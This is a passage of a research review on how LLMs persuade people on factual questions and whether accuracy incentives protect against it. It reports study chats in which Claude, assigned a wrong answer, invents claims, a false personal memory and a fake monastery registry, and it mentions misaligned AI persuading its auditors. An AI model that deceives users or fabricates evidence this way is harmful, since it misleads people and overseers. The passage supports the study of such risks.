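# Human susceptibility to AI persuasion on factual questions, and how far accuracy incentives protect against it

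## How persuasion on factual questions is measured

Experiments on AI persuasion over factual questions test how often people change an answer because an AI system argued for another one, and whether paying people for right answers makes them harder to persuade. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, an online quiz. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and could win a bonus for accuracy. Most of them had a chat partner for every question, either another participant or an AI, and the researchers warned them that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The partner was a persuader, instructed to argue for one of the two answers to each question, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one.

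One quiz item asked whether the Beagle was the ship on which Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage, which it was. A quiz taker typed that they were not sure. The AI partner, assigned to argue for "false", replied that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour and that people confuse the ships because Darwin wrote about beagles. It also claimed to remember studying the matter in a history of science class. All of this was false, but the quiz taker had at most three minutes to answer, was not allowed to look anything up, and had money at stake.

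The AI in that chat, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces written replies. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to LLMs every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that campaigns and lobbies with the best AI could beat rivals who have better arguments, and that people who run scams or spread disinformation would no longer need to hire humans to persuade their targets. They also warn that an AI system with goals its makers never intended may be able to persuade the people who audit it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, add that many of the risks from unreliable or ill-intentioned AI depend on human judgement, since the system does damage only if somebody believes it or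 acts on what it recommends.

### Facts and opinions

Much of the research on AI persuasion deals with opinions. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader (for a median of 14 minutes in the first study), and then rated the same stance again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Champion-level debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI persuaders raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses the same kind of before-and-after rating and adds a follow-up a month later, when 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

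This is a sensible way to study politics, but it has limits. A policy stance has no correct answer, so nobody can say whether a person who moved 13 points towards it now sees the matter more clearly or less. Ratings are also self-reported, and Schoenegger and colleagues point out that self-reports carry fairly large measurement errors. People who change their ratings may also not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares effects on attitudes with effects on behaviour across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and finds no correlation between the two. In its second study, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but had no detectable relation to the change in their behaviour.

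Because a factual question has a checkable answer, researchers can distinguish truthful persuasion (arguing for the correct answer) from deceptive persuasion (arguing for an incorrect one). They can randomly assign the direction for each question, so that the same quiz taker encounters both. They can also pay quiz takers for accuracy, which isn't possible with opinions on topics like immigration.

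"Deceptive" persuasion here means arguing for the incorrect answer, whether or not the persuader knows it is incorrect. For most of their questions, Schoenegger and colleagues gave the persuader the correct answer, so a persuader who argued for the incorrect one knew it was false. But they also included forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, for which the persuader had only recent trends to go on. The researchers coded the correct answers to the forecasts two weeks later.

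Factual quizzes have their own weakness, which is that few people mind being wrong about trivia. People's political views are tied to their friends, habits and sense of self, but giving way on a trivia question has almost no social consequences. Schoenegger and colleagues concede that this may make persuasion easier in a quiz than elsewhere. Quiz takers may also choose the persuader's answer without really believing it, because they assume the persuader probably knows better. Researchers therefore often ask them to rate their confidence in each answer.

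### Counting the people who moved

The simplest measure is compliance, the share of questions on which the final answer is the one the persuader argued for. It is easy to misread as the effect of persuasion, because it also counts answers people would have given anyway.

Suppose that 100 people answer a question on their own and 70 get it right. Another 100 similar people answer it after talking to a deceptive persuader, and 55 get it right. (The numbers are invented, but they are close to the averages Schoenegger and colleagues found, 70.2% and 55.1%.) Compliance in the second group is 45%, but 30 people would have got the question wrong without the persuader. The persuader's net gain is therefore 15 people, or 21% of the 70 who would otherwise have been right.

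The first group, the unaided condition, answers without a persuader or an AI. Without this group for comparison, we can learn very little about the persuader from a compliance figure. The 21% is the persuasion rate, which is the net share of people moved among those who would otherwise have given the other answer.

Economists were using this measure well before anyone had a chatbot to test. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to put advertising, election campaigns and fundraising appeals on one scale. Their formula is

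f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all. Researchers seldom observe y0 directly, so they usually put yC in its place.

Both divisions matter. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group got a letter, and 80% of people were going to vote regardless, the letters could have raised turnout by at most two points (10% of the remaining 20%), so the persuasion rate is 50%. They also cite a real experiment from the 1920s, in which a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%. The card gained nine of the 67 points still available, a persuasion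 rate of 13.4%.

In a quiz where every treated person has to chat with the persuader and no one in the unaided condition does, eT − eC equals 1, so the formula simplifies to (yT − yC) / (1 − yC). For a deceptive persuader, the behaviour of interest is giving the wrong answer, so the invented example comes to (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.70, the same 21% as before. Exposure matters again when people can choose whether to consult the AI, because fewer wrong answers could mean either that people resisted the advice or that they never asked for it.

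Now give the same 100 people a truthful persuader, and let 82 of them answer correctly.

| Persuader argues for | Right unaided | Right after the chat | Compliance | Net number moved | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the wrong answer | 70 | 55 | 45% | 15 | 15 of 70, or 21% |
| the right answer | 70 | 82 | 82% | 12 | 12 of 30, or 40% |

The truth looks almost twice as persuasive as falsehood when measured by compliance, but falsehood is slightly ahead on the number of people moved. The truth is ahead again on the persuasion rate, because only 30 people were left to convince and 12 of them changed their minds. All of these figures are correct, even though they rank truth and falsehood differently. Anyone comparing two persuaders, or two experiments with questions of different difficulty, therefore needs to know how many people were right to begin with.

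The persuasion rate is also flawed, because it is a net figure. Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, define the quantity people usually have in mind as the probability that a person does what the message urges after hearing it, given that the same person would not have done so otherwise. No experiment of this kind can observe that probability directly, since nobody both hears the message and doesn't hear it. The net figure equals it only if the message never dissuades anyone who would otherwise have done what it urges.

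In a quiz, a persuader arguing for a wrong answer could easily move some people to the right one, since they may find the argument feeble or the conversation may jog their memory. Suppose 70 of 100 people would answer correctly alone, and 55 do after hearing the persuader. The net persuasion rate is 15 out of 70, or 21%. But the totals would be the same if all 30 people who would have been wrong switched to the right answer and 45 of the 70 who would have been right switched to the wrong one. The persuader would then have misled 45 out of 70, or 64%. Jun and Lee prove that, from the totals alone, the true rate could lie anywhere between these two figures. The upper limit is far-fetched, since it requires bad arguments to lead every mistaken person to the right answer. But as long as everyone in the treated group hears the persuader, the true rate is at least the net rate.

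Jones and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people the same questions before and after a discussion. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, rating their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. The researchers could therefore see who changed their answer, in which direction, and how far confidence shifted even when the answer stayed the same. However, people who see a question twice may change their minds even without an adviser, and people who have already committed to an answer may become more reluctant to change it. The choice of questions also affects the result. The last conversation, which served as the main test, covered a question on which the participant had been least confident in the first two experiments and one on which the participant had been highly confident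 in the other two. Any comparison of success rates between the two pairs of experiments should note this difference.

Accuracy is also harder to interpret when quiz takers may decline to answer, which researchers call suspending judgement. It can then fall because people were misled or because they sensibly said "I don't know", whereas with only two options a fall always means more wrong answers. Experimenters have to count wrong answers and refusals separately to distinguish the two causes.

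### Putting money on the answer

An accuracy incentive is money that depends on giving correct answers. Researchers may pay a set amount per right answer, as Shaw and Nave did in the third of their studies of people reasoning with access to an AI. They may instead reward only the top scorers, as Schoenegger and colleagues did by offering the most accurate quiz takers £10, twice the fee for taking part. They can also penalize errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) paid $0.10 for each right answer, deducted $0.10 for each wrong one, and did neither when a participant declined to answer.

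These schemes reward different behaviour. If a right answer earns money and a wrong one costs nothing, any guess is worth making. Under the rule that Marcoccia and colleagues used, someone whose chance of being right is p can expect to gain 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p) dollars by answering. This is positive only when p is above one half, so a person who cares about the money should skip questions they are more likely to get wrong than right. A prize for top scorers most strongly motivates people who think they have a chance of winning it, and someone who has already missed four questions may stop caring about the fifth. The sums are also small. Six questions at ten cents each pay at most sixty cents, far less than is at stake in a medical decision or a pension.

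Whether paying people for accuracy improves their answers is easily confused with whether it reduces the harm a misleading adviser does. Payment might improve answers simply by making people try harder, whether or not they have an adviser.

In the invented quiz, 70 people out of 100 were right alone and 55 were right after talking to a deceptive persuader. If offering money raises these figures to 76 and 61, both groups improve by six points, but the persuader still lowers scores by 15 points and the persuasion rate barely changes (15 of 76, or 20%). If the figures instead become 70 and 62, payment has not helped people working alone, but it has cut the persuader's effect from 15 points to eight. Someone who looked only at the people who talked to the persuader would see scores rise by six points in the first case and seven in the second, and might well conclude that payment had protected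 them equally in both.

Researchers need four groups to tell these cases apart: paid and unpaid, each with and without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues designed three of their five experiments this way. Schoenegger and colleagues offered the bonus to all their quiz takers, so their experiment can show that people with money at stake still gave in to an AI, but not how much worse they would have done without the money. Even with all four groups, it is harder to determine whether payment reduces the AI's influence than whether paid people give in to it, because the answer is a difference between two differences, and chance error in every group adds to its uncertainty.

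## Why people accept a persuader's answer

When a persuader recommends an answer, a quiz taker has to weigh it against what they already believed. That means judging how likely they were to be right alone, whether the persuader knows better, and how good the argument is. Disagreeing may also feel rude if the persuader might be human. People don't consider these things in a fixed order and often skip some, but misjudging any one of them can be enough to produce a wrong answer.

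### When switching makes sense

Giving up an answer because someone else recommends another is often the right thing to do. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a quiz taker thinks A is right with probability p. An adviser who has considered the question independently says B. The adviser's reliability, r, is the probability that the answer it recommends is correct. If B is right, the adviser says B with probability r. If A is right, the adviser says B only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that B is right is now

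r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p]

This is more than one half exactly when r is greater than p, so the quiz taker should switch whenever the adviser is more likely to be right than they were.

Suppose someone is 70% sure that the answer is A rather than B, and an adviser says it is B. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the probability of B rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so the person should switch. If the adviser is right only half the time, the probability of B stays at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35), or 30%, so the person should keep A.

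The formula assumes that the two make mistakes independently, but the rule for switching holds even if they don't. When two people disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, and over many questions the more accurate person will be right more often. Shared mistakes only change how sure the switcher should be. If the quiz taker and the 80%-accurate adviser are both wrong on 15% of questions, rather than the 6% expected if their mistakes were independent, the adviser is right in 75% of their disagreements instead of 63%.

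So compliance is a fault only when it comes from misjudging the adviser's reliability or the quality of the argument. Reliability was very easy to misjudge in the quiz run by Schoenegger and colleagues. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same design, in which the persuader was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer to each question. The persuader's reliability, r, was therefore 0.5, and the bare recommendation carried no information. The quiz takers did not know this, or whether their partner was a person or an AI. Anyone who suspected an AI, and had found that AI assistants usually get trivia right, could reasonably have guessed a much higher r. But even an LLM that can correctly answer 95% of trivia questions has a reliability of 0.5 if a coin toss decides which answer it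 argues for.

With r at 0.5, only the argument could help a quiz taker. An argument is evidence to the extent that it is easier to argue well for the truth than for a falsehood. If a persuader can argue equally convincingly for either answer, the argument should not change anyone's mind. A quiz taker who didn't know about Darwin's voyage could not find out, within the chat, that the AI had invented its case against the Beagle.

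### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists have studied advice for decades, mostly with advisers who give an estimate but no reasons. In the usual set-up, one person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and answers again. Bonaccio and Dalal published an integrative review of this research in 2006, *Advice taking and decision-making*. One of the most robust findings in the field is that people take too little advice, which may seem at odds with reports of chatbots talking people out of correct answers.

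Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them each question again, with their own estimate next to another student's, and paid them one shekel (about $0.30) for every final estimate that was more accurate than average. He measured the weight of advice as

w = (f − i) / (a − i)

where i is the initial estimate, a is the advice and f is the final estimate. In his sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the student's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. A student who then settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.27. (The canal opened in 1869.)

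The average weight the students gave to advice was also 0.27. Their advisers were about as accurate as they were, and Yaniv calculates that the best average weight would have been 0.44. But even this limited use of advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and giving the advice more weight would have reduced it only a little more.

In Yaniv's second study, students who knew less discounted advice less. Those with the better initial estimates gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own view and only 0.17 when it was far away, while those with the worse initial estimates gave it a weight between 0.44 and 0.53 at every distance. This is sensible, since by the switching rule a person with a low p should switch more often. But it also means that the general tendency to discount advice offers little protection to people who are unsure of the answer.

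Yaniv's third study is closer to the quiz, because half the advice pointed away from the truth. A computer generated the advice by adding years to each person's first estimate or subtracting them. People gave somewhat more weight to the helpful advice, even though it came without reasons, presumably because it agreed better with what they could remember. But they still gave some weight to the misleading advice, and their average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4. Participants could again earn a bonus for accuracy.

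Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's, so their own view seems to have more support. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had already proposed this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv argues that vanity and stubbornness explain the pattern less well, because people who know less take more advice, and because his respondents answered privately and never had to defend their first estimate.

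*Context of advice*, a review of research on how people discount advice, describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues secretly swapped the labels on two estimates, so that people saw the adviser's estimate as their own and their own as the adviser's. People then favoured the estimate they believed was theirs. If people favoured their own estimates only because they could recall their reasons for them, they should have stuck with the number they had actually worked out. Simply believing that an opinion is their own seems to make people give it more weight.

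If Yaniv is even partly right, a chatbot should meet less resistance than his advisers did, because it gives reasons for its answers. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an LLM were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the LLM's answer. Yaniv's respondents also always wrote down an estimate before getting advice, whereas a quiz taker who starts chatting before settling on an answer has no opinion of their own to favour.

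His weights don't translate directly into compliance, though. Someone estimating a date can move a quarter of the way towards the adviser's answer, while someone choosing between two options has to keep their answer or switch. Weights based on best guesses can also miss part of the effect of advice. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a good adviser largely agrees with people, their estimates barely move but their confidence goes up significantly. An AI that confirms a wrong answer could therefore do harm by making people more confident in it, even if nobody changes their answer.

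### Arguments and cues

Once a persuader gives reasons, the quiz taker can examine them or rely on something easier, such as whether the persuader seems to be an expert. According to Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), two theories of how people choose between these had inspired most research on persuasion by the late 1990s. One is the elaboration likelihood model (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do a lot of it take the "central route", where the quality of the arguments determines how much they change their minds. People who do little take the "peripheral route" and respond to cues such as the speaker's credentials or charm.

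Chaiken (1980) proposed the other theory, the heuristic-systematic model, in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*. It assumes that people are trying to judge whether a message's conclusion is valid, however hard they think about it. Systematic processing means studying the arguments, and heuristic processing means applying a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Rules save effort but are less reliable, so the theory predicts that people will study the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

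The two theories make much the same prediction, which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 students a recording in favour of a comprehensive exam that students would have to pass to graduate. Some students believed the exam might begin the following year, and so affect them, while others believed it was ten years off. Some heard strong arguments based on statistics, while others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Some thought the recording came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others thought a local high-school class had prepared it.

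The students responded mainly to the quality of the arguments when the exam might affect them, and mainly to the source when it couldn't. The evidence that the source mattered more to the unaffected students is not strong, because that difference only just reached statistical significance.

Chaiken's own experiment produced a similar pattern. A university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to later discuss the topic found six arguments more convincing than two, regardless of whether they liked him. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by whether they liked him, but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues object that six arguments can work as a cue too, since a listener can notice that there are many without considering whether any is good. The objection matters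 more now that a machine can produce six arguments as easily as two, because a motivated quiz taker may feel that they are weighing the evidence when they are mostly noticing how much of it there is.

Both theories suggest that paying people for accuracy should make them attend more to arguments and less to cues. But people are unlikely to process a message systematically unless they are able to as well as motivated, which takes enough knowledge and time (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015), and payment provides neither. In a factual quiz, the argument for an answer often consists of further factual claims, such as that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour. Thinking hard about that claim helps people who remember that the Endeavour was Captain Cook's ship. Anyone else can only judge whether it sounds plausible, and a competent liar will choose false claims that do.

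A source's credibility may influence even people who study the arguments. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), readers with an unimportant task relied only on the source's credibility, however strong or weak the message was. Readers with an important task and a clear message relied on its content. But a credible source can also bias how people interpret the content, and the risk is greatest when the message is ambiguous. A quiz taker who has decided that the AI is knowledgeable may therefore judge its doubtful claims too favourably.

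Relying on cues can be reasonable. A credential is evidence of a persuader's reliability, and it may be the best evidence available to someone who can't assess the argument. Cues mislead when a persuader can display them without having the reliability that normally goes with them.

### The appeal of a confident adviser

People use confidence as a cue to how much an adviser knows, and it is easy to display. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme probabilities than the record justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also credited that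 adviser with more knowledge and, in the third experiment, with more correct calls. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

In Price and Stone's third experiment, the preference for the overconfident adviser was, if anything, stronger among people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. By contrast, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The results may differ partly because enjoying thought is not the same as stopping to reflect.

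Trusting confident people is a defensible rule of thumb, since they tend to be right more often than hesitant people, although the link can be weak. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether people abandon this rule when it fails them. In the first study, 184 participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their head and shoulders, and better guesses improved their chances of winning $100. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

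People gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In the second study, the researchers withheld information about the advisers' accuracy or charged for it, and confident advisers swayed people whether or not their advice was right. Participants were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record than a hesitant one's. This last result seems to me the most worrying, because it means that confidence can discourage people from checking whether it is justified.

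Liu and colleagues suspect, from the wording of the quiz chats, that LLMs persuade partly by expressing more conviction than people do. A human adviser who bluffs risks being found out by someone they will meet again, but an AI system that talks to a stranger for three minutes does not.

### Giving way in public

People also agree with others to avoid the awkwardness of disagreeing. Asch (1956) gave the classic demonstration in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. In groups of seven to nine, male students said aloud, one after another, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student answered after hearing nearly all of them. The task was easy, as students who judged the lines on their own were more than 99% accurate.

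Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports that about a third of the answers on those 12 rounds went along with the group, and that three-quarters of the students gave way at least once. About two-thirds of the answers were still correct, and the British Psychological Society notes that 95% of the students defied the group at least once, a figure that textbooks tend to omit. The study is therefore weaker evidence of blind conformity than many people remember.

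Asch interviewed the students who gave way. Some had gone along knowing that the group was wrong, others had come to doubt their own judgement, and a few said they had seen the lines as the group described them. Simply Psychology attributes most of the yielding to the wish not to stand out. These differences in belief matter for AI persuasion because only the students who doubted themselves had been persuaded in the ordinary sense, and a count of wrong answers does not separate them from the others.

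It was also reasonable for the student in Asch's experiment to doubt himself. Suppose someone is 99% sure of one answer to a two-option question, and three independent people, each right 90% of the time, all give the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the three are right is about 88%. Asch's groups were larger. Their answers weren't independent, but the student had no reason to suspect that the others had agreed on them in advance.

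A private chat with one partner removes most of the social pressure. Nobody else sees the final answer, so a quiz taker who agrees out of politeness can still enter what they really think, with a chance of a bonus for doing so. Some pressure may remain, because the quiz takers didn't know whether their partner was human, and people can feel awkward about contradicting even a patient machine. But this probably explains little of the compliance with AI persuaders. Quiz takers who gave a wrong answer after such a chat probably resemble the students who doubted themselves more than those who hid what they thought. Payment should also affect the two groups differently, since it gives people a reason to stop pretending but no new reason to trust their own judgement.

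### Are people gullible by default?

None of these accounts settles whether people believe a new source until something goes wrong or doubt it until it earns their trust. Psychologists disagree sharply about this.

Daniel Gilbert revived the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people at first accept a claim just by understanding it. Rejecting the claim is a further step that takes time and attention. In experiments Gilbert published with Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone in 1990, people read statements about the meaning of words in an unfamiliar language and learned after each one whether it was true. When another task interrupted them at that moment, they later tended to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. On this view, the source hardly matters at first. A fluent AI should be most persuasive when people are hurried or distracted, and more time should help them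 reject its false claims.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people presume others are telling the truth and start to doubt them only when something prompts it: an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from somebody else. This presumption is useful because most of what people hear is honest, and they could learn very little if they checked every sentence. It also means that a good liar can sometimes deceive them. A fluent AI system provides few of these prompts. It has no shifty manner and no obvious motive to lie about, for example, the name of Darwin's ship, and its answers are usually coherent. The theory therefore implies that people will believe an AI system from the first message and stop only when they catch it saying something false.

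Dan Sperber and colleagues take the opposite view in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, and communication would collapse. Since it hasn't, people must have ways of checking both the source (the speaker's competence and intentions) and the content (whether it fits what they already know). Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* similarly suggests that people discount advice because their own minds work for their benefit, while others may want to mislead them, so it makes sense to favour their own views. Arguments then let people accept good advice they would otherwise discount.

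Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and argues that people are, if anything, too hard to persuade. Most propaganda and advertising, he says, changes few minds. Gilbert's experiments used claims the participants knew nothing about, but people tend to reject a claim straight away when it clashes with something they know. On Mercier's view, people should place little trust in an unknown machine just because it is fluent. It would have to persuade them with arguments, and true answers should have an advantage wherever the listener knows enough to check.

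Experiments with LLMs offer some support for both Levine's theory and Sperber and Mercier's. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an LLM adviser from the early questions and pulled back only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, as Levine's theory would predict. In the first of their experiments, participants trusted the adviser even though the consent form had said that the study involved some deception. But persuaders arguing for the truth did better than those arguing for falsehoods only when people had been very confident of their first answer. This fits Sperber and Mercier's theory, because those people had something to check the claims against.

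The positions are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. People do seem to check what they hear, but they rely on what they already know and on signs of competence that used to be hard to fake. A quiz taker who half-remembers the answer has some defence against a false argument, but one who doesn't know it has to judge by how the persuader sounds, and an LLM sounds much the same whether it is right or wrong.

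## What makes an AI's messages persuasive

An LLM's messages may persuade people because they sound certain, are long, contain many facts, or are tailored to the reader. These features are hard to separate because longer messages usually contain more facts, and messages with many facts tend to sound certain. So if persuasive messages share one of these features, that is only weak evidence that the feature made them persuasive. Experiments that deliberately change a feature give better evidence, although most also change something else.

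### Sounding certain

People taking the quiz gave Claude's suggested answer about eight percentage points more often than a human persuader's. To find out why, Liu and colleagues analyzed the wording of more than 6,500 chats. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, while the human persuaders wrote only 14, even though they earned more when they succeeded. Claude's sentences were twice as long, and it used about 18 difficult words per chat, compared with two for the humans. Relative to how much they wrote, the human persuaders used more hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably". Claude used more "maximizers", words for the top end of a scale, such as "absolutely" and "completely".

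The researchers used mediation analysis to find out which of these differences could explain Claude's lead. For each feature, they multiplied how much more of it Claude's messages contained by how much compliance rose with it. The product, called the indirect effect, is the part of the lead that the feature could explain, assuming no other factor accounts for the link between the feature and compliance.

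Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about ten more points of compliance, giving an indirect effect of 1.5 points. In a model that also included total word count, hedges, emotional tone and "boosters" (weaker intensifiers such as "very"), maximizers were the only feature with a statistically significant indirect effect, at 1.4 points of a 7.9-point lead, which leaves most of the lead unexplained. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

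These findings are all correlational, because the researchers did not vary how often Claude used words like "absolutely". They also had not planned the analysis in advance. The count of maximizers is crude too. The list of eight includes "ultimately" but not "definitely", and Claude's false story about Darwin and the Endeavour contains none of the eight.

A follow-up study with another LLM, DeepSeek v3, weakens the case that strong wording itself persuades. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive, and it did no better than human persuaders on the kinds of question that both studies included. Liu and colleagues estimate that its maximizers gave it a 1.6-point advantage over human persuaders, but that features they had not measured put it at a disadvantage of about 4.6 points. Certainty may help, and something else about DeepSeek may have put people off,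 or maximizers may merely accompany whatever made Claude persuasive. The two studies also used different groups of participants, so the comparison between the models is not randomized.

In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI persuaders were clearly more persuasive than human persuaders, even though they used fewer maximizers (words such as "completely"). The AI persuaders also hedged less, but adjusting for hedges, boosters and maximizers together did not reduce their advantage.

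Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations of an AI's predictions were. Their 320 participants judged whether students had passed a course, or whether people earned more than a certain amount, after seeing a prediction from GPT-4o that was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of similar length. The style of explanation made no meaningful difference to participants' accuracy. Reading an explanation made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. However, participants learned the correct answer after every case, which may have limited how much forceful wording could mislead them.

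### Packing in facts

The evidence that facts make messages persuasive is stronger and comes from far more data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 LLMs, which argued for one of 707 political stances. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and, in some conditions, extra training to make it more persuasive. The effects below are in points of agreement.

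| Change | Effect without the change | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as released in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
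| Giving the model information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power is a prediction from a line fitted to 17 models. The bigger models may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers could not change size alone. But the trend was similar among open models (ones that outsiders can download and retrain) after the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way.

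Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, and it shapes how the model behaves in conversation. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size but had different post-training. The difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain the researchers predict from 100 times as much computing power. The comparison shows that post-training matters, but not which part of it, because only OpenAI knows what it changed.

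For their own post-training, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were.

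The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 27% larger than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than that basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws people out about their own experiences.

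The methods that made AI messages more persuasive also tended to increase the number of checkable claims. When told to provide facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Across all the conditions in the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also organize its case better, so the evidence that the claims themselves persuade people is only correlational.

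### Fitting the case to the listener

Many people fear that AI will persuade by using what it knows about each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 participants in short debates. Each participant debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents of both kinds received sociodemographic details about the participant. When GPT-4 with these details and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement (odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to 64.4%).

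That comparison changes two things at once, because the better persuader was an AI and also had the details. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their value. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%), so the data fit anything from no benefit to odds that more than double.

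The larger political study is much more precise. Its researchers put personal information into the model's instructions, its training and the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version gained more than one point. The two studies use different scales, so their estimates aren't directly comparable. They don't contradict each other, though, because the interval from the debates is wide enough to include a small effect. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader's personal attributes.

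Background data may matter less than the chance to answer what the listener has just said. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more. A conversation also contains more text, so some of that gain may come from length. But being able to reply can help a deceptive persuader, as it did in one of the quiz chats. Claude argued that "Luther" was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany, and mentioned historical documents. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude came up with a monastery registry in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther".

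### Skilled human persuaders

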